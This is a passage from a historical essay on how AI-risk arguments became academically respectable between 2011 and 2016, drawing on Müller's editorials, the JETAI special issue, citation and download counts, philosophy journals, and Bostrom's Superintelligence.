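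Free admission explains the large audience at AGI-Impacts more simply than openness to the argument does. Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AGI conference that week, announced that everyone attending it could go to AGI-Impacts free, and most of them did.

Three of the eight JETAI papers that passed blind review had authors who helped run the joint event: Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh on one, Sandberg on another, and Ben Goertzel on the third. Blind review offers limited protection here because the field was so small that a referee who received an abstract on whole brain emulation in 2012 could probably guess that Sandberg had written it.

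Müller also published opponents of the risk argument. He put Dreyfus immediately after Bostrom in the 2012 issue and ended the 2016 book on risk with Bishop. Since he gave critics such prominent places, he probably wasn't trying only to promote the argument. But none of the nine JETAI papers was mainly a rebuttal of it, so readers of the journal issue did not get the reply that was in the later book.

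### Müller's changing verdict

Müller repeatedly returned to the question of whether this was a proper subject for scholars. In his published report on the Thessaloniki conference, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October* (Müller 2011), he saw a "move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity, and gave Dreyfus, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yampolskiy as examples. Since Dreyfus thought the idea was a fantasy, Müller must have meant that respectable people were now arguing about it, not that they accepted it.

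A few months later Müller was more confident. In his introductions to the *Minds and Machines* issue and the Springer proceedings, he mentioned "the now acceptable notion of the 'singular' event of machines surpassing human intelligence". He did not say who had accepted it, but he thought the continued success of technical AI had made people more willing to discuss human-level machines as a real possibility.

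In his 2014 editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller judged the word "singularity" to be "pretty much discredited in academic circles", though he made an exception for Chalmers and the debate around him. He associated the word with Kurzweil's optimism and with people who treat intelligence as a matter of computing power. He also complained of amateurism and "vitriolic exchanges" in the printed comments in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book he otherwise considered academically respectable.

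His verdicts of 2012 and 2014 are compatible, because the first is about an idea and the second is about the word "singularity". But he had little evidence for the second. He reported that only one submission to AGI-Impacts had the word in its title or subtitle, and that nobody writing in the issue used it for the future of AI. But the call for papers had used the terms "superintelligent machines" and AGI, and people submitting to a conference tend to use its vocabulary. A chapter with "singularity" in its title had appeared in his own proceedings the year before. Springer later published another collection of essays, *The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017), and two of its four editors, Yampolskiy and Armstrong, had written for the JETAI issue.

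Müller also feared that the work itself might come to "look more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". Nobody knew what form a superintelligence would take, or whether it would be an agent with goals at all, and AI in 2014 did little to narrow the possibilities. If a machine were far more intelligent than people, they might be unable to understand its behaviour even if they knew a great deal about the machine.

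The comparison with theology is fair when an author draws detailed conclusions about a being nobody has observed, but less fair to arguments that state their conditions. Bostrom's claim about an agent with an unlimited final goal can be right or wrong even if nobody knows whether such an agent will exist, and critics can check each step. Müller thought we should proceed cautiously, and he did not suggest stopping.

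Müller's two later introductions differ in tone. In the one for the Synthese volume, dated February 2015, he distinguished "small ethics", which covers AI's effects on areas such as jobs, surveillance and weapons, from "big ethics", which covers its effects on humanity as a whole. He thought academic discussion of big ethics was fairly new and expected much more of it. As signs of renewed interest in the philosophy of AI, he mentioned that the main association of AI researchers had invited him to speak about it and that Dennett had written on Twitter that the field was "getting interesting again". Dennett posted this on 19 September 2013, two days before the conference began.

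Müller also cited the survey as a reason to think about the long term, and made the same mistake as the journalists. He wrote that 30 per cent of the experts thought the outcome would be bad or very bad, but 30 per cent was roughly the average probability the experts had given to such an outcome.

In the 2016 book on risk, Müller described a divide between "normal ethics", concerned with particular uses of AI, and people concerned with existential risk. He complained that the existential-risk side had no time for cognitive science or for the traditional questions about consciousness and meaning, which Bostrom's book had dealt with in a footnote. The complaint about cognitive science is stronger, because if intelligence depends on a body and an environment, as several speakers in Thessaloniki believed, that could affect what kind of machine people can build and how quickly it could improve.

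He thought both sides might be wrong. He wrote that "we need to talk" and argued that if superintelligence is possible but not certain, philosophers should study its consequences and also take seriously the arguments that it will never come. He repeated the 2014 warning about theological speculation and added one about "ideological fervour".

### Four kinds of respectability

A subject can be called respectable when scholars can cite its literature without embarrassment, when referees have approved that literature, when established critics think it worth answering, or when people outside the field use it. The evidence differs a good deal between these four senses.

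The venues made the argument easier to cite. In 2010 the Singularity Institute's reading list had nothing from a mainstream philosophy journal. By the end of 2012 a writer could cite Chalmers for the intelligence explosion and Bostrom for the two theses about goals. Philosophers were still writing papers about those theses more than ten years later.

The JETAI papers had a slower start. *Special Issue* (2014), the issue's page on the publisher's website, gives citation counts up to June 2015. The papers by Omohundro and Kornai had two citations each, and the other seven had one each. Müller's editorial cites all nine papers, so it could account for nine of the eleven citations. By these counts, scholars made almost no use of the papers in their first year, though a year is a short time to collect citations and JETAI was not a heavily cited journal. Its impact factor for 2013 was 0.527, which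 means that articles from the previous two years averaged about half a citation each that year.

Nearly all the papers passed some form of review, which is evidence of basic competence and relevance. For many of them, though, only conference participants, fellow authors or Müller judged the complete argument.

The best evidence that philosophers took the subject seriously is the quality of its critics. Dennett and Prinz replied to Chalmers, Allen replied to Yudkowsky and Omohundro, Dreyfus published in the same journal issue as Bostrom, and Danaher wrote a careful criticism in *Minds and Machines* in 2015. This evidence has a weakness, however, because Dreyfus, Bishop and Proudfoot spent much of their effort on other questions, such as whether machines could think or whether belief in the singularity resembled a religion. They paid less attention than Danaher, who was broadly sympathetic,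 to the claim that a capable machine with a bad goal would be dangerous.

Download figures are the main evidence about readers outside the field. Müller reported about 20,000 downloads of the JETAI papers from the journal's site in the first year, and said that three of the journal's five most downloaded papers were from the issue. The publisher's figures for each paper give a less flattering picture:

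| JETAI paper | Views to June 2015 |
|---|---:|
| Omohundro | 17,559 |
| Sandberg | 2,020 |
| Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh | 702 |
| Brundage | 526 |
| Ted Goertzel | 194 |
| Yampolskiy | 144 |
| Potapov and Rodionov | 97 |
| Kornai | 62 |
| Ben Goertzel | 52 |

Half of the papers had fewer than 200 views. Apart from Omohundro's and Sandberg's papers, everything in the issue, including Müller's editorial, had about 1,000 views or fewer, so an article cannot have needed many readers to reach the journal's top five.

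PT-AI says its Thessaloniki proceedings had about 15,000 downloads a year, or 500 for each of the 30 chapters. The eight JETAI papers other than Omohundro's averaged about 475 views in a little over a year. The publishers may count differently, but there is no sign that papers about AI risk usually drew more readers than papers about the philosophy of AI in general. PT-AI also reports that the Synthese volume, which had only one chapter about superintelligence, had 41,000 downloads in its first year, twice the JETAI figure.

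A download also doesn't show that anyone read the paper, let alone found it convincing. Many of Omohundro's readers came from news stories about killer chess robots. The survey was more useful to outsiders. Journalists, the World Economic Forum and Etzioni all argued from its numbers, though some misread them.

### The general philosophy journals

*Minds and Machines* and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* are specialist journals that a philosopher who works on knowledge or ethics may never read. Publication in a leading general journal would have been stronger evidence that the profession as a whole had accepted the subject.

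Judging by how later writers describe the debate, general philosophy journals seem to have begun publishing on it later. In a critique of the singularity hypothesis, Thorstad listed its defenders and earlier discussions of it: Chalmers's articles, books by Bostrom and Russell, older papers by Good and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and the collections edited by Eden and by Callaghan and colleagues. None of these appeared in a general philosophy journal, but Thorstad's critique was published in *Philosophical Studies*, according to Riley Harris, who summarised it for the Effective Altruism Forum.

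Thorstad was introducing a topic and had no reason to list every article, so he may have left out one or two papers in general journals. A partial exception is "Why we need friendly AI", a seven-page article that Muehlhauser and Bostrom published in *Think* in 2014. *Think* is a general philosophy journal, but it is aimed at the public, so an article there does not show what professional philosophers thought.

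AI risk seems to have become a respectable subject in philosophy without becoming a central one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which Müller wrote, includes superintelligence among the main debates, but puts it at the end of the list, among the "more abstract notions", after privacy, automated decisions and employment. *Review Essay* (2025) discusses a book that grew largely out of a 2016 conference at New York University, and reports that AI ethics has since turned away from speculative long-term worries and towards problems such as privacy, fairness and bias.

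### Bostrom's book and the public warnings

Most people who heard the risk argument in these years heard it from sources other than conference volumes. In 2016, Müller attributed the spread of the idea of existential risk from AI since the JETAI issue to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the warning that Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had published in the press, and the many media reports that followed.

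Judging by the dates, the academic venues probably had little to do with the newspaper warning. Omohundro's paper went online on 10 April 2014, and *The Independent* printed the article by Hawking and the others on 1 May. The article's headline was about *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. The film is a more obvious reason for the article's timing than Omohundro's paper, although the paper could have influenced the article in those three weeks. Russell had known about the argument for years. He had summarised Yudkowsky's version in his textbook, and in August 2013, before he spoke at PT-AI, he had asked an audience of AI researchers what would happen if their field succeeded.

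The leaders of the main AI association were probably also reacting to the publicity when they published a statement on doomsday scenarios online in January 2015. They wrote it for general readers who had been seeing alarming headlines.

The venues had a larger influence through *Superintelligence* itself. Bostrom's two theses about goals appeared in *Minds and Machines* two years before he used them in the book, and by then three referees had commented on them and Dreyfus had argued against him in print. He would very likely have written those chapters anyway, since he had made the same basic argument in 2003. The survey depended more on the venues. About two thirds of its responses came from people who had attended the conferences in Thessaloniki and Oxford, so without those conferences Bostrom and Müller would have had far fewer expert responses to report.
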